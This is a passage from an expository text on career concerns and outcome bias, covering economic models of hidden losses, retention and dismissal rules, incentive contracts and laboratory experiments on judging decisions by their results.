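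She therefore admits a loss only while her reputation is worth less than £210,000 a year, or below 87.5 per cent (210/240). The longer she continues, the more outsiders believe that nothing has gone wrong. If they start with 60 per cent confidence in the loan, her reputation reaches 87.5 per cent after about 4.3 years. If the first loss comes later than that, she hides it and keeps the loan going indefinitely. Outsiders understand this, so her reputation stops rising, and they worry increasingly that she is hiding losses.

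The problem can be worse in good times. If outsiders start with 70 per cent confidence, the manager stops admitting losses after only three years. Fewer loans are bad, but the expected cost of keeping bad ones going rises from about £25,000 to £37,000 per loan in present value. Halac and Kremer show that a rough public test of loan quality can also increase this cost, although a perfect test would leave the manager nothing to hide. A good result on a rough test raises her reputation and makes her hide losses sooner, and the harm from this can outweigh the benefit of a bad result.

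These conclusions apply when managers learn from bad news. An inventor waiting for a breakthrough learns from good news, and becomes more pessimistic as time passes without any. She also continues for too long, but higher expectations justify a longer wait, so they can reduce the waste. An early public test always helps.

### Judging the decision instead of the result

The outsiders in Halac and Kremer's model see what the manager does but never see her losses, yet she makes bad decisions to impress them. This is a problem for the view that boards should judge the decision and ignore the result. Prat (2005) shows in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* that watching an agent's decisions can make them worse.

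Suppose an adviser must recommend entering a market or staying out. The market is equally likely to be growing or shrinking, and the right choice is to enter only if it is growing. An able adviser always recognises a growing market but can only guess when it is shrinking. A less able adviser guesses in both cases. Nobody knows which kind she is, and she is equally likely to be either.

If advisers follow their own information, a board that sees both the recommendation and what happened to the market reaches these conclusions:

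| Recommendation | Reputation if the market grows | Reputation if it shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Enter | 67% | 50% |
| Stay out | 0% | 50% |

Recommending entry is never worse for an adviser's reputation and sometimes much better. If her information points to a shrinking market, she knows the market still has a one-in-three chance of growing. She can expect a reputation of 56 per cent if she recommends entry and 33 per cent if she tells the board to stay out. She therefore recommends entry whatever she thinks. All advisers do the same, so they are right only half the time and the board learns nothing about their ability.

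If the board sees only whether the choice turned out to be right, her reputation is 60 per cent after a right choice and 40 per cent after a wrong one. She does best by being right as often as she can, so she follows her information and is right 62.5 per cent of the time. The board gets better decisions and learns something about her.

The problem arises because ability helps advisers recognise only growing markets, so "enter" looks like the cleverer answer. If able advisers were equally good at recognising both kinds of market, neither answer would look cleverer, and an adviser could safely follow her information. Prat derives the exact condition, which depends on how much more strongly one answer signals ability than the other.

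The board in this example also sees what the adviser chose but not her reasons. If it could check the evidence she had, it would learn nothing more about her ability from her recommendation, and she would gain nothing by changing it. Judging the decision therefore requires a reliable record of the evidence, made before anyone knows the result. If she writes the record herself, the problem may remain, since she can make the evidence fit the clever answer.

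Hiding the choice is often impossible. A board always knows that its adviser recommended a purchase, whereas investors can see a fund's return without seeing its portfolio. Liu (2026), in *Motivating Careerists*, studies an official who decides whether to attempt a reform and then how hard to work on it. The public always sees whether there was a reform, and wants to keep officials who share its goals.

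Liu finds that the public may be better off if it sees whether the reform succeeded but not how hard the official worked. If the public sees only the result, success is a sign that he shares its goals, so he has to make the reform work to keep his job. If it also sees his effort, he can keep his job by working hard even if the reform fails. He may then do only as much as he needs to convince people, although in some cases that is more than he would have done for the sake of the result.

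## When dismissal after a failure makes sense

Agents avoid risky projects, gamble or hide losses partly because a failure may cost them their jobs. Whether a board should dismiss someone who has failed depends on who would replace her. The simplest *retention rule*, meaning the rule by which an observer keeps or replaces an agent after seeing the record, compares the two people:

**replace the agent if newcomer's expected results − incumbent's expected results > cost of replacement**

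The rule does not include the money already lost, because that money is gone whoever advises the company next year. The failure matters only as evidence about the incumbent's future results.

### What a newcomer would add

After one failure, the adviser who chooses between contractors has a reputation of 44 per cent, while a newcomer from the same pool starts at 50. High ability adds nine percentage points to the success rate, so the board can expect the newcomer to do better by

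(0.50 − 0.44) × 9 = 0.54 percentage points per project.

Suppose a success is worth £100,000 more to the company than a failure, and the board looks 50 projects ahead, which is about five years' work. The newcomer would bring in an extra £27,000 on average. A recruiter's fee and a few weeks of handover could easily cost more than that, in which case the board should keep the adviser. The next table gives the point at which it should let her go:

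| Cost of replacement | Replace her if her reputation is below | Failures in a row needed, from her first project |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 46% | 1 |
| £50,000 | 39% | 2 |
| £100,000 | 28% | 4 |
| £200,000 | 6% | 12 |

If replacing her costs more than £225,000, the board should keep her even if it knows for certain that she has low ability.

One failure can be enough to justify dismissal when the work is very easy, because it can lower the estimated chance that an adviser is able from 50 to 9 per cent. If the success rates of able and less able advisers again differ by nine percentage points, a newcomer is then worth about £184,000 more than that adviser over 50 projects.

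### Waiting for more evidence

So far the board has had only one chance to decide. If replacing the adviser costs £20,000, doing so now gains £7,000 on average compared with keeping her for all 50 projects. The board could instead watch ten more projects and replace her if six or fewer succeed. There is a 44 per cent chance that she does better and the board never pays for a replacement. This plan gains about £21,700.

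The board could also review a newcomer after ten projects, which raises the gain from hiring one now to about £19,800. Waiting is still better, but only by about £2,000. Most of the apparent value of waiting comes from the option to review someone later, which the board has with either person.

The argument can favour a newcomer over a long-serving incumbent. An incumbent known to succeed 62.5 per cent of the time is as good on average as a newcomer whose success rate is equally likely to be 67 or 58 per cent, but the board can keep the newcomer if she turns out well and replace her if she doesn't. Hermalin and Weisbach (2017), in *Assessing Managerial Ability*, show that a chief executive must therefore be better than the average newcomer to keep the job, even if replacement is free. An adviser whose record is a single failure is still nearly as unknown as a newcomer, so this reason for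 replacement hardly applies to her.

### Dismissal as a threat

A board may also dismiss people who fail so that everyone has a reason to try. Suppose all advisers have the same ability, so the board has nothing to learn about it. Preparing for a project raises the chance of success from 50 to 70 per cent, but takes up evenings that an adviser values at £10,000. Her job is worth £100,000 more to her than the next best one.

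If the board dismisses a random half of the advisers who fail, an adviser who prepares lowers her risk of dismissal by 10 percentage points. That is worth £10,000 to her, just enough to make her prepare. Everyone then prepares, but 30 in 100 still fail, and 15 in 100 lose their jobs even though the board knows they were only unlucky.

The policy can still be worth its cost. Preparation adds £20,000 to the average value of a project, while replacing 15 advisers in 100 at £20,000 each costs £3,000 per project, though advisers may demand higher pay for the risk of dismissal. But once a project has failed, the board would rather forgive the adviser, since her replacement would be no better. If advisers expect to be forgiven, they stop preparing, so the board has to commit to the policy beforehand, for example through a contract or a reputation for keeping its word.

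Outsiders can't easily tell why a board dismissed an executive. The company's share price should rise if the board has found someone better, and fall if it has paid to replace the executive with someone equally good. But Hermalin and Weisbach explain that the price may also rise because investors learn that the board is strict, or fall because they learn that the board had seen bad news about the executive.

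The same logic applies to pay. In Holmstrom's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), an employer sets pay as if using the result to work out whether the agent tried, even though the contract has already made sure that she did and there is "nothing to infer". If an adviser's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of her pay, the best contract has a simple form:

**pay = average pay + *m* × (1 − chance of this result without preparation / chance with preparation)**

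*m* is just large enough to make her prepare. For a success the bracket is 1 − 0.5/0.7, or 0.29, and for a failure it is 1 − 0.5/0.3, or −0.67. The pay cut after a failure is more than twice the bonus after a success, because a failure is stronger evidence that she didn't prepare than a success is that she did. If average pay is £100,000 and she dislikes preparing about as much as losing a tenth of her pay, she earns £113,000 after a success and £69,000 after a failure.

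### Which failures to excuse

A board that punishes bad luck does not have to punish all of it. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, proves that a contract should use extra information exactly when it adds to what the result shows about the agent's effort. If a natural disaster destroys a crop, the landowner cannot tell from the harvest how hard the farm workers tried, so he should not hold them responsible for the loss. If a machine breaks down, the owner should find out whether the repairman looks after the part that failed.

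Suppose that one project in ten fails because of a currency crash, however well the adviser has prepared. If the board can see the crash and excuses the failures it causes, prepared advisers have an unexcused failure 20 per cent of the time and unprepared ones 40 per cent. The difference is still 20 points, so dismissing half of those with an unexcused failure is still enough to make everyone prepare. But only 10 advisers in 100 lose their jobs, instead of 15.

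So it matters whether the board can see that a failure was bad luck. If it can see the crash, it can excuse the adviser, because her laziness could not have caused a crash. But it can't safely excuse her just because it believes that every adviser prepared, since they prepared only because the board doesn't excuse failures on those grounds.

Holmstrom's result covers noisy information too, as long as it is free, so even casual supervision helps. When information is expensive, an employer can save money by investigating only after bad results. Removing all luck from a contract can also have drawbacks. In his lecture, Holmstrom warns that oil company executives may make worse investments if their pay no longer varies with the price of oil. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb find that less noisy results can weaken the incentive to work, and that the gain from greater precision can shrink towards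 zero.

Employers also have milder punishments than dismissal. Madsen, Williams and Skrzypacz (2025), in *Performance Incentives with Multiple Instruments*, show that the cheapest way to motivate people often includes denying some well-suited workers a promotion after a failure. Suppose promoting a worker is equally likely to bring the firm anything from a loss of £50,000 to a gain of £50,000, and the worker values promotion at £20,000. Normally the firm promotes everyone who would bring a gain. If it requires a gain of at least £5,000 from those who have failed, their chance of promotion falls by five percentage points. On average, this costs the worker £1,000 but the firm only £125, because each promotion it gives up would have gained it less than £5,000.

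A board that needs the threat of dismissal can apply this idea by dismissing the people who were only just worth keeping, rather than drawing lots.

### Punishments that enforce themselves

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, study a cartel whose members see the market price but not how much the others produce. A low price may mean weak demand or secret overproduction by a member. The members respond to a low price with a price war, and after a while go back to restricting output. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so every price war follows a fall in demand that no member caused.

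The firms still have to fight a price war after a low price, because the threat of one deters cheating. If cheating gains a firm £2 million and raises the chance of a low price by 30 percentage points, the war must cost each firm at least £6.7 million to deter it. Once a war starts, each firm takes part willingly, because it would gain nothing by holding back its output while the others produce more. A board that has threatened to dismiss an unlucky adviser, by contrast, saves money by relenting. It will carry out the threat willingly only if it expects that, once forgiven, she would do worse than a newcomer.

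### Replacing an incumbent with a good reputation

Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025), in *Replacement and Reputation*, show how voters could come to expect exactly that. In their model, some politicians are good and always work. The others are opportunists, who enjoy holding office but dislike working. Voters see results, which depend on effort and luck, and in each period they keep the incumbent or replace him with a newcomer from the same pool. They want whoever is more likely to work in the current period, so they follow the retention rule with effort in place of ability. If reputation is the probability that a politician is good, then

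**chance that he works = reputation + (1 − reputation) × chance that an opportunist in his position works**.

Suppose that 30 per cent of newcomers are good and always work, and that the rest are opportunists who work 60 per cent of the time when new. A newcomer then works with a probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 72 per cent. If an incumbent has a 50 per cent chance of being good, but an opportunist in his position would work only 20 per cent of the time, he works with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 60 per cent. Voters should then replace him if the drawbacks of doing so are small, even though he is more likely to be good than a newcomer is.

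Kartik and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which voters replace a politician after a failure they know was bad luck. New opportunists work some of the time. A politician whose first result is good stays in office and works from then on, whether he is good or an opportunist, so voters can't learn which he is from his later results. When he eventually has a bad result, everyone knows that he worked and was unlucky, and his reputation is still better than a newcomer's. Voters replace him anyway, because the fear of being replaced is what makes an opportunist work, and they expect one who survived a failure to stop.

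The weak point is what voters expect of a politician who survives such a failure. In this equilibrium no politician does, so if the voters are wrong, experience can't correct them.

The main theorem distinguishes environments where voters can get all politicians to work all the time, provided politicians are patient enough, from those where no amount of patience is enough. Suppose that working reduces the value of a period in office by 30 per cent. Suppose also that work leads to a good result, and shirking to a bad one, 80 per cent of the time. Voters can then get everyone to work all the time if politicians value the next period at least 45 per cent as much as the current one. If results match effort only 60 per cent of the time, the figure rises to 94 per cent. If working also halves the value of a period in office, voters can't get everyone to work all the time, however patient politicians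 are.

Where incentives can be strong enough, there is an equilibrium in which everybody always works, but there are others in which shirking never stops and even good politicians eventually lose office. Kartik and colleagues prove that every equilibrium without lasting effort involves replacing some incumbents who have a better reputation than a newcomer.

Where incentives are too weak to make opportunists behave, every equilibrium ends with a good politician permanently in office. Opportunists shirk often enough that voters can identify them from their results, and voters eventually remove them all. A good politician may also lose office through bad luck, but each one has some chance of building a reputation so high that voters never replace him, and eventually one does. Good long-run results are therefore certain only in this case.

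The theorem does not establish how long this takes, and it assumes politicians never retire. If they do retire, effort can't become permanent, but good politicians hold office nearly all the time when retirements are rare. Kartik and colleagues also leave open whether selection works as well when voters plan ahead.

### When the threat backfires

An agent who expects to lose her job whatever she does has little reason to work. Kartik and colleagues warn that frequent replacement of civil servants can become a norm that destroys their motive to build a reputation.

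Probation can fail in a similar way. Suppose a recruit can learn a job by giving up evenings she values at £10,000, and the learning will be worth £15,000 to her if she stays. If she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of being dismissed for reasons she can't affect, learning has an expected value of £12,000 and she does it. If she thinks the chance is 40 per cent, the expected value is £9,000 and she doesn't. When ability shows only in people who have learned the job, able and less able recruits then do equally poorly, and the firm can't tell them apart. A firm that dismisses recruits quickly to find the best ones may therefore end up choosing almost at random.

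The threat of dismissal can also make the record less reliable. Sun (2024) models an evaluator who decides whether and when to fire an agent, while the agent can pay to hide bad news. In this setting, a record with few failures may mean that the agent has hidden many.

A very good record can weaken the threat of dismissal too much. In Schottmüller's *Too good to be truthful* (2019), an adviser knows whether he is competent, and his goals differ somewhat from his client's. As his reputation improves, the client becomes less likely to fire him for incompetence, so he has more to gain from pursuing his own goals.

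Suppose an adviser's job is worth £300,000 to him, and slanting his advice would gain him £20,000 but raise the risk of failure by 10 percentage points. If one more failure would cost him the job, slanting his advice loses him £30,000 on average, which is more than he gains, so he is honest. If his record is so good that he would keep the job after a failure, he slants his advice. A client who expects this may replace him even though he is almost certainly competent. In Schottmüller's model, dismissal is least likely when the client is unsure whether the adviser is competent.

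The argument depends on the adviser and the client having different aims. If the adviser wanted exactly what the client wants, he would have no agenda to push, and a spotless record would be a good reason to keep him.

### How boards decide

Hermalin and Weisbach apply the retention rule to chief executives, using profits instead of a binary record. Suppose ability varies between executives with a standard deviation of £1 million, luck has a standard deviation of £2 million, and replacing an executive costs £500,000. The board attributes a fifth of any shortfall in profits to ability, as in Holmstrom's model of career concerns, so it replaces an executive only if profits are at least £2.5 million below what it expected. This happens 13 per cent of the time.

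Better information makes this decision more accurate, but it also makes dismissal more likely, and executives want higher pay for the risk. The next table assumes that losing the job costs an executive £500,000, and that the firm has to compensate him for this in advance:

| Standard deviation of luck | Chance of dismissal | Firm's gain from being able to replace him | Extra pay | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
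| So large that profits reveal nothing | 0% | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| £2 million | 13% | £30,000 | £66,000 | −£36,000 |
| £1 million | 24% | £100,000 | £120,000 | −£20,000 |
| Zero | 31% | £198,000 | £154,000 | £44,000 |

On these numbers, the firm does best with perfect information and does better with none than with middling information. A board with middling information can't avoid this loss by promising to ignore what it learns, because after a bad year it gains by replacing the executive.

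Hermalin and Weisbach also explain why successful executives often face less scrutiny. In their model, a board chooses how closely to monitor the chief executive, and directors who are less independent of him monitor less. An executive who has done well is hard to replace, so he can bargain for higher pay and for friendlier directors, who make him more likely to keep his job. The board gives way more easily on directors than on pay, because slightly weaker monitoring does it very little harm at first, while every extra pound of pay costs it a pound. Hermalin and Weisbach therefore predict that boards become less independent the longer an executive stays, and that independent boards are quicker to dismiss after poor results.

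All of this assumes that the board follows Bayes' rule. Hermalin (2017), in *Biased Monitors*, studies boards that react too strongly to new results, and notes that much of the analysis can be reversed for boards that react too little. With the same executives, and a board that is certain to receive the information, the effects are:

| Share of a shortfall the board attributes to ability | Shortfall that leads to dismissal | Chance of dismissal | Strength of the incentive to work |
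|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (reacts too little) | £5 million | 1% | 15% of normal |
| 20% (Bayes' rule) | £2.5 million | 13% | normal |
| 40% (reacts too much) | £1.25 million | 29% | 160% of normal |

A board that reacts too little keeps executives it should replace, and its executives have less reason to work because it seldom fires them for a bad result. It also expects to use information about them less, so it spends less on monitoring, which weakens their incentive further.

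A board that overreacts to new results dismisses too many executives and spends too much on monitoring, but its executives work harder. Hermalin shows that the firm can benefit overall. In one example, Bayes' rule gives the new result half the weight, but the firm does best if its board gives it three-quarters. The firm benefits only if the extra effort is useful. If executives respond by making this year's profits look better at the expense of later ones, overreaction does more harm, and by the same reasoning a board that is slow to change its mind could do better than one that follows Bayes' rule.

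A board can dismiss an executive quickly without being biased. Directors from outside the company may know less about an executive when he starts, so under Bayes' rule they should give more weight to his first results. Hermalin suggests that the growing share of outside directors could help explain why chief executives have had shorter tenures and higher pay.

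## Laboratory experiments on judging and being judged

Hermalin assumes that boards react too much or too little to new results. Baron and Hershey tested how real people react in experiments where participants judged other people's decisions. The participants received every relevant fact that the decision-maker had, so the result should not have changed their judgements.

### The medical vignettes

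In one case, chest pain has forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. Participants rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

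Operating is the better choice if only years of life count. The operation gives the man a 92 per cent chance of 15 more years, or 13.8 years on average, compared with ten years in pain without it. Baron and Hershey chose a death rate of 8 per cent because pilot tests suggested it would make the decision look difficult.

Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania judged 15 medical cases. On average, they rated the physician's decision to operate on the heart patient 0.85 if the man lived and −0.05 if he died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the result was good. Students rated the successful version higher in 44 per cent of comparisons and the failed version higher in 9 per cent, and otherwise rated the two equally. The effect might have been larger if each student had seen only one version, because many remembered their earlier rating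 and repeated it.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they ought to have taken the results into account. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven had still rated successes higher. Four of the eight wrongly believed that they had ignored the results.

In a later experiment, students also predicted each physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100. Baron and Hershey told them that somebody else performed the operations and that the physician knew nothing beyond the facts given. Twenty-five students agreed that the result should not affect this prediction, but a good result still raised their predictions by 3.4 points. Some of those who disagreed seemed to treat luck as a lasting trait. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

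### Could the participants have been right?

A board that lacks the adviser's information is right to learn something about the adviser's judgement from a failed purchase. Participants in an experiment may think they too lack information, whatever the experimenter tells them. In ordinary life, a patient's death during surgery sometimes does mean that a doctor missed something.

Because death is rare in the heart case, even a small doubt about the physician's judgement could justify a large change of opinion when a patient dies. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the physician overlooked a sign that this patient's risk was really 30 per cent. If the patient dies, that chance rises to 48 per cent by Bayes' rule. If he lives, it falls to 16 per cent. The participant would be right to think less of the decision after a death, although Baron and Hershey would count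 this as bias. They accept that participants may not have believed what they read, but argue that a judge who has no good reason for disbelief is still biased.

Several of their cases make this explanation less plausible. In some versions the patient makes the decision himself, and he is unlikely to know more about his risk than the participant does. In the first experiment, the effect of the result was 0.48 points when the patient decided, compared with 0.80 when the physician decided.

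Another experiment used gambling instead of medicine. Forty students judged a man who could take $200 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $300, with a fair roulette wheel deciding the gamble. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated even the safe choice higher if the gamble would have lost (15.1) than if it would have won (9.3). Nobody has inside information about a fair roulette wheel, so doubts about what the man knew cannot easily explain these ratings.

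In the last experiment, a student who looked only at results would prefer the worse decision-maker. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was choosing a deck of cards for both of them, and that a red card would win each of them $20. One deck was half red and the other had an unknown mixture. In one version, the classmate drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one. Switching was right if the first card was black but a mistake if it was red, because a red card is evidence that the unknown deck contains more red than black.

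A student judging by the quality of the thinking should therefore have preferred the classmate who lost. But after the classmate won, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and one became less willing. After a loss, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. About half the students in each group did not change their minds.

### The 2023 replication

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people recruited online. Each person saw only one version, just as a board sees only one outcome, so nobody could compare a success with an otherwise identical failure. The effect size in the table is the difference between the mean ratings for the two versions, divided by the standard deviation of the ratings.

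| Who decided to operate | Rating after success | Rating after death | Difference | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.77 |

These effects are large. In the original experiment they were 0.53 for the physician and 0.21 for the patient, although Aiyer and colleagues warn that effect sizes from the two designs are not strictly comparable.

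Participants rated the physician and the patient almost equally after a success, but rated the physician about half a point lower after a death, perhaps because some of them suspected that a doctor should have known better. The ratings of the patient are therefore probably the safer measure of bias.

The replication also casts doubt on the idea that people go against their own principles when they judge by results. Only 44 of 705 respondents said that the outcome definitely or probably should not count, and most thought that it should. Some of that majority may have been defending the rating they had just given, since the question came afterwards. The 44 still rated successes higher, with an effect size of 0.64, though the small group makes this a rough estimate.

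Neither study included a version without a result, so they cannot show whether success improves people's opinion of a decision or failure damages it.

Outcome bias may also be less reliable in other kinds of judgement. Gino, Shu and Bazerman reported that chance results changed people's views of how ethical a decision was. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not confirm this in its main planned analysis.

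### Blame with real money

Participants lose nothing by being unfair to a doctor in a story. In *Why Blame?*, Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini (2013) instead recruited 554 economics students for experiments in which their judgements affected what other people earned. An agent chose either a lottery or a safe payment, and the money went to an observer. A public roll of a die decided the lottery, and the observer learned its result even if the agent had chosen the safe payment.

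The observer could then divide up to $15 of the experimenters' money between the agent and another agent chosen at random. Each observer and agent met only once.

Observers gave less to an agent who chose the lottery if it lost, and less to an agent who played safe if the lottery would have won. They did this even though they had seen the die and knew that the agent could not control it. They could not keep the money they withheld, and they had no obvious reason to teach the agent a lesson, because they would not meet him again.

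The experiment included the other participant to rule out a simpler explanation, that disappointed people are less generous to everybody. Observers treated their own agents worse than that explanation predicts. They did so again in further experiments where there was a direct cost and they made 25 decisions instead of ten.

Gurdal and colleagues suggest that people carry over a habit from situations in which blaming the unlucky makes sense, such as when an employer has to pay workers less after a failure so that they keep trying. Results can also be evidence of how carefully an agent examined the options. If a risky venture pays $30 when it might have paid nothing, it was probably more promising than it looked. *Why Blame?*, the University of Melbourne's summary of the study, explains that an agent who passed it up may not have examined it carefully. Neither reason applied in the experiment,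 because a die decided the outcome, but people may have reacted as if both did.

The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, and people do not always blame others for bad luck. Gurdal and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which participants did not, including some where the person being judged could show that they had made a sacrifice.

Blame of this kind could lead agents to make worse choices. The economist Moritz Loewenfeld predicts that observers with outcome bias can end up rewarding agents for choosing the option that the observers themselves like least. For example, suppose that one roll of a die decides what two lotteries pay:

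| Roll | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lottery A** | £7 | £1 | £2 | £3 | £4 | £5 |
| **Lottery B** | £1 | £2 | £3 | £4 | £5 | £6 |

Lottery A is better because it offers the same chance of each amount up to £5 and a top prize of £7 instead of £6. But lottery B pays £1 more on five rolls out of six. An observer who compares what she received with what the other lottery would have paid will usually be disappointed with A. An agent who expects her to blame him therefore has a reason to choose B.

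### Luck matters even when effort is visible

In *Understanding outcome bias*, Brownback and Kuhn (2019) let observers see exactly how hard agents had worked, so they didn't need the results to judge effort. Luck still affected the observers' judgements of the agents, so missing information about effort can't explain this effect.

The bias also weakened agents' incentives to work. Suppose preparation raises the chance of success from 50 to 70 per cent. If an observer pays £100 to anyone who prepares, preparing is worth £100 to the agent. If she ignores preparation and pays £100 for success, preparing is worth only £20 on average, because it raises the chance of success by only 20 percentage points. If she pays £50 for each, it is worth £60. Letting luck affect the payment therefore weakens the incentive when she can see preparation, though she has little choice but to pay for success when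 she can't.

Brownback and Kuhn tested two remedies, and neither worked. The first gave people control over the information about luck. Observers with this control did not avoid the information that biased them, and agents with it used the observers' bias to reduce their own punishments. The second had third parties with no stake in the result do the judging. This suggests that a board can't remove the bias just by hiring outside reviewers. It may also have to keep the result from them, as the poker players did when they discussed difficult hands.

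The same bias seems to appear in investment. Aiyer and colleagues cite an experiment by König-Kersting and colleagues (2021) in which the results of risky investments affected people's trust in the agents who had made them, even though chance alone determined the results.

Rubin and Sheremeta (2016), in *Principal–Agent Settings with Random Shocks*, studied how luck affects a working relationship. An employer offered a wage, and a worker then chose how much effort to give. Adding random shocks to the worker's output lowered both wages and effort, whether or not the employer could see the shocks. This suggests that employers' inability to tell bad luck from laziness was not the only problem.

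### When the result is the only clue

People do much better when a result is informative, as when they predicted a stranger's quiz answers from a single correct one. Mercier and colleagues repeated that study with 772 Americans and included some strangers who had given a wrong answer instead.

Mercier and colleagues checked the predictions against the answers of people who had taken the quiz. The true probabilities explained 83 per cent of the variation in participants' average predictions. They explained 84 per cent after a wrong answer and 73 per cent after a correct one, so failure did not confuse participants.

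A model based on Bayes' rule explained 89 per cent of the variation in the average predictions. A simpler rule explained 36 per cent. It assumes that a stranger who answers a question correctly knows at least enough for a question of that difficulty, and that one who gets it wrong knows less. Another rule, which places the stranger's knowledge slightly above or below the difficulty of the question, explained 56 per cent.

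This doesn't prove that participants gave a single answer the right weight. Mercier and colleagues set the model's number for how much luck affects an answer to the value that best fitted the participants' predictions. If everyone read too much into one answer, that value would be too low, and the model might still fit well. Real boards may also include people like the 108 of 899 recruits whom the study excluded for contradicting information they had just read, for example by predicting that the stranger would know an answer he had already got wrong.

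In a third study, 296 participants chose which question to see the stranger answer next. The most informative question is usually one the stranger has about an even chance of getting right. Participants chose informative questions more often than they would have by picking at random, but a crude rule of choosing a harder question after a correct answer and an easier one after a wrong answer described their choices slightly better than the Bayesian model did. So people seem better at interpreting evidence about ability than at deciding what evidence to look for.

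The quiz differs from the outcome bias experiments in several ways. Participants were predicting what somebody knew, not rewarding or punishing anyone, and they had a good idea of how hard each question was. Most importantly, they had no other information about the stranger, so his answer was useful. The same habit of learning from results could therefore produce good judgements in the quiz and bad ones about a roulette wheel.

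Observers can also make mistakes even when they are right to consider the result. In *By chance or by choice?*, Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh studied leaders who chose between two investments for a group. The investment that cost the leader more was more likely to turn out well for everybody. The others saw only the result and had to judge whether it came from the leader's choice or luck. On average, they attributed good results to luck more than they did bad results, so successful leaders received too little credit.

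Suppose half of leaders choose the costlier investment, which succeeds 75 per cent of the time, while the cheaper one succeeds 25 per cent of the time. The group should then think there is a 75 per cent chance that the leader chose the costlier investment after a success, and a 25 per cent chance after a failure. A group that answered 65 and 25 would be right about failure but would give too little credit for success.

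The objection that results carry information applies to these experiments to very different degrees:

| Experiment | What the observer knows | What the result can add |
|---|---|---|
| Medical cases (Baron and Hershey; Aiyer and colleagues) | The decision and the stated odds | Nothing, unless the observer doubts those odds |
| Roulette wheel (Baron and Hershey) | The decision and the exact odds | Nothing |
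| Public roll of a die (Gurdal and colleagues) | The decision and the roll | Nothing |
| Visible effort (Brownback and Kuhn) | Effort and luck | Nothing about effort |
| Group investments (*By chance or by choice?*) | The result, but not the decision | Evidence about the leader's choice |
| Quiz answers (Mercier and colleagues) | One answer and roughly how hard the question was | Evidence about the stranger's knowledge |

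The board whose purchase failed is closer to the last two cases, because it never saw what the adviser knew. But unlike the quiz participants, it doesn't know how difficult the task was, and Mercier and colleagues expect someone reasoning correctly to change her mind more slowly in that situation. The wheel and die experiments show that people can react to a result they should ignore. They don't measure how much a board would overreact to a result that should lower an adviser's reputation from 50 to 44 per cent.

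### How agents choose when others will judge them

Katok and Siemsen tested the theory that people take on unnecessarily difficult tasks to protect or improve their reputations. They recruited 192 participants at the University of Cologne, half as agents and half as employers. Each agent was either able or less able for the whole session, and knew which. Agents chose between an easy and a difficult option in each of 48 rounds, making 4,608 choices in total. After each choice, the computer determined success or failure at random, using odds the agents knew.

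The employer saw whether the agent had succeeded and what chance each type of agent had with the option he chose. She then decided on a promotion *P* between 0 and 1, which determined the agent's pay. To make her report her honest opinion, Katok and Siemsen paid her *P* − *P*²/2 if the agent was able and −*P*²/2 if he was not. If she believes that he is able with probability *q*, her average payment is

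***qP* − *P*²/2**,

which is highest when *P* = *q*. It therefore paid her to set the promotion equal to the agent's reputation, and Katok and Siemsen explained this to both sides.

For comparison, some agents had no reputation to protect. Their employers did not see the result and earned more by setting the promotion equal to the chance of success. These agents did best by choosing the easy option. The table shows how often agents succeeded in each version:

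| Version | Able agents succeed | Less able agents succeed |
|---|---|---|
| No concern for reputation | 89% | 58% |
| Concern for reputation | 83% | 44% |
| Concern for reputation, and the employer sees both options | 82% | 52% |
| Concern for reputation, and a bonus for success | 83% | 53% |

Concern for reputation lowered the success rate by 6 percentage points for able agents and by 14 points for less able ones. Less able agents without this concern chose the difficult option only 21 times in all.

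The comparison probably overstates how much of this was a deliberate attempt to manage reputation. Agents with no reputation to protect earned more by choosing the option more likely to succeed, so a careless choice cost them money. Agents concerned only about reputation earned nothing directly from success, and a careless choice often hardly affected their pay. In one choice, for example, less able agents had a 45 per cent chance of success with the easy option and 14 per cent with the difficult one. Choosing the difficult option raised their expected reputation by only a fifth of a percentage point. Some of them may not have thought carefully about the choice.

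But reputation influenced their choices. Agents were more likely to choose the difficult option when it offered a larger gain in reputation, even after Katok and Siemsen allowed for the chances of success. In half of the pairs, the difficult option did relatively little for an able agent's reputation, so it was relatively attractive to less able agents. They chose it 36 per cent of the time in these pairs and 22 per cent in the others.

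### What visible options and bonuses changed

When employers could see both options, this pattern reversed. Less able agents chose the difficult option 22 per cent of the time in the first set of cases and 28 per cent in the second, which brought them closer to the able agents. They did not copy the able agents completely, though in theory they should have. One reason may be that employers gave four extra points of promotion to agents who chose the difficult option. Choosing it could therefore benefit an agent even when a fully rational employer would not have been impressed.

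Showing employers both options helped less able agents succeed more often, but it didn't make employers better at recognising ability. Employers who saw both options gave able agents promotions about 12 points higher than those they gave less able agents, compared with a gap of 16 points when employers saw only the chosen option. Katok and Siemsen had expected the gap to widen, because more agents should have chosen the options that revealed most about their ability.

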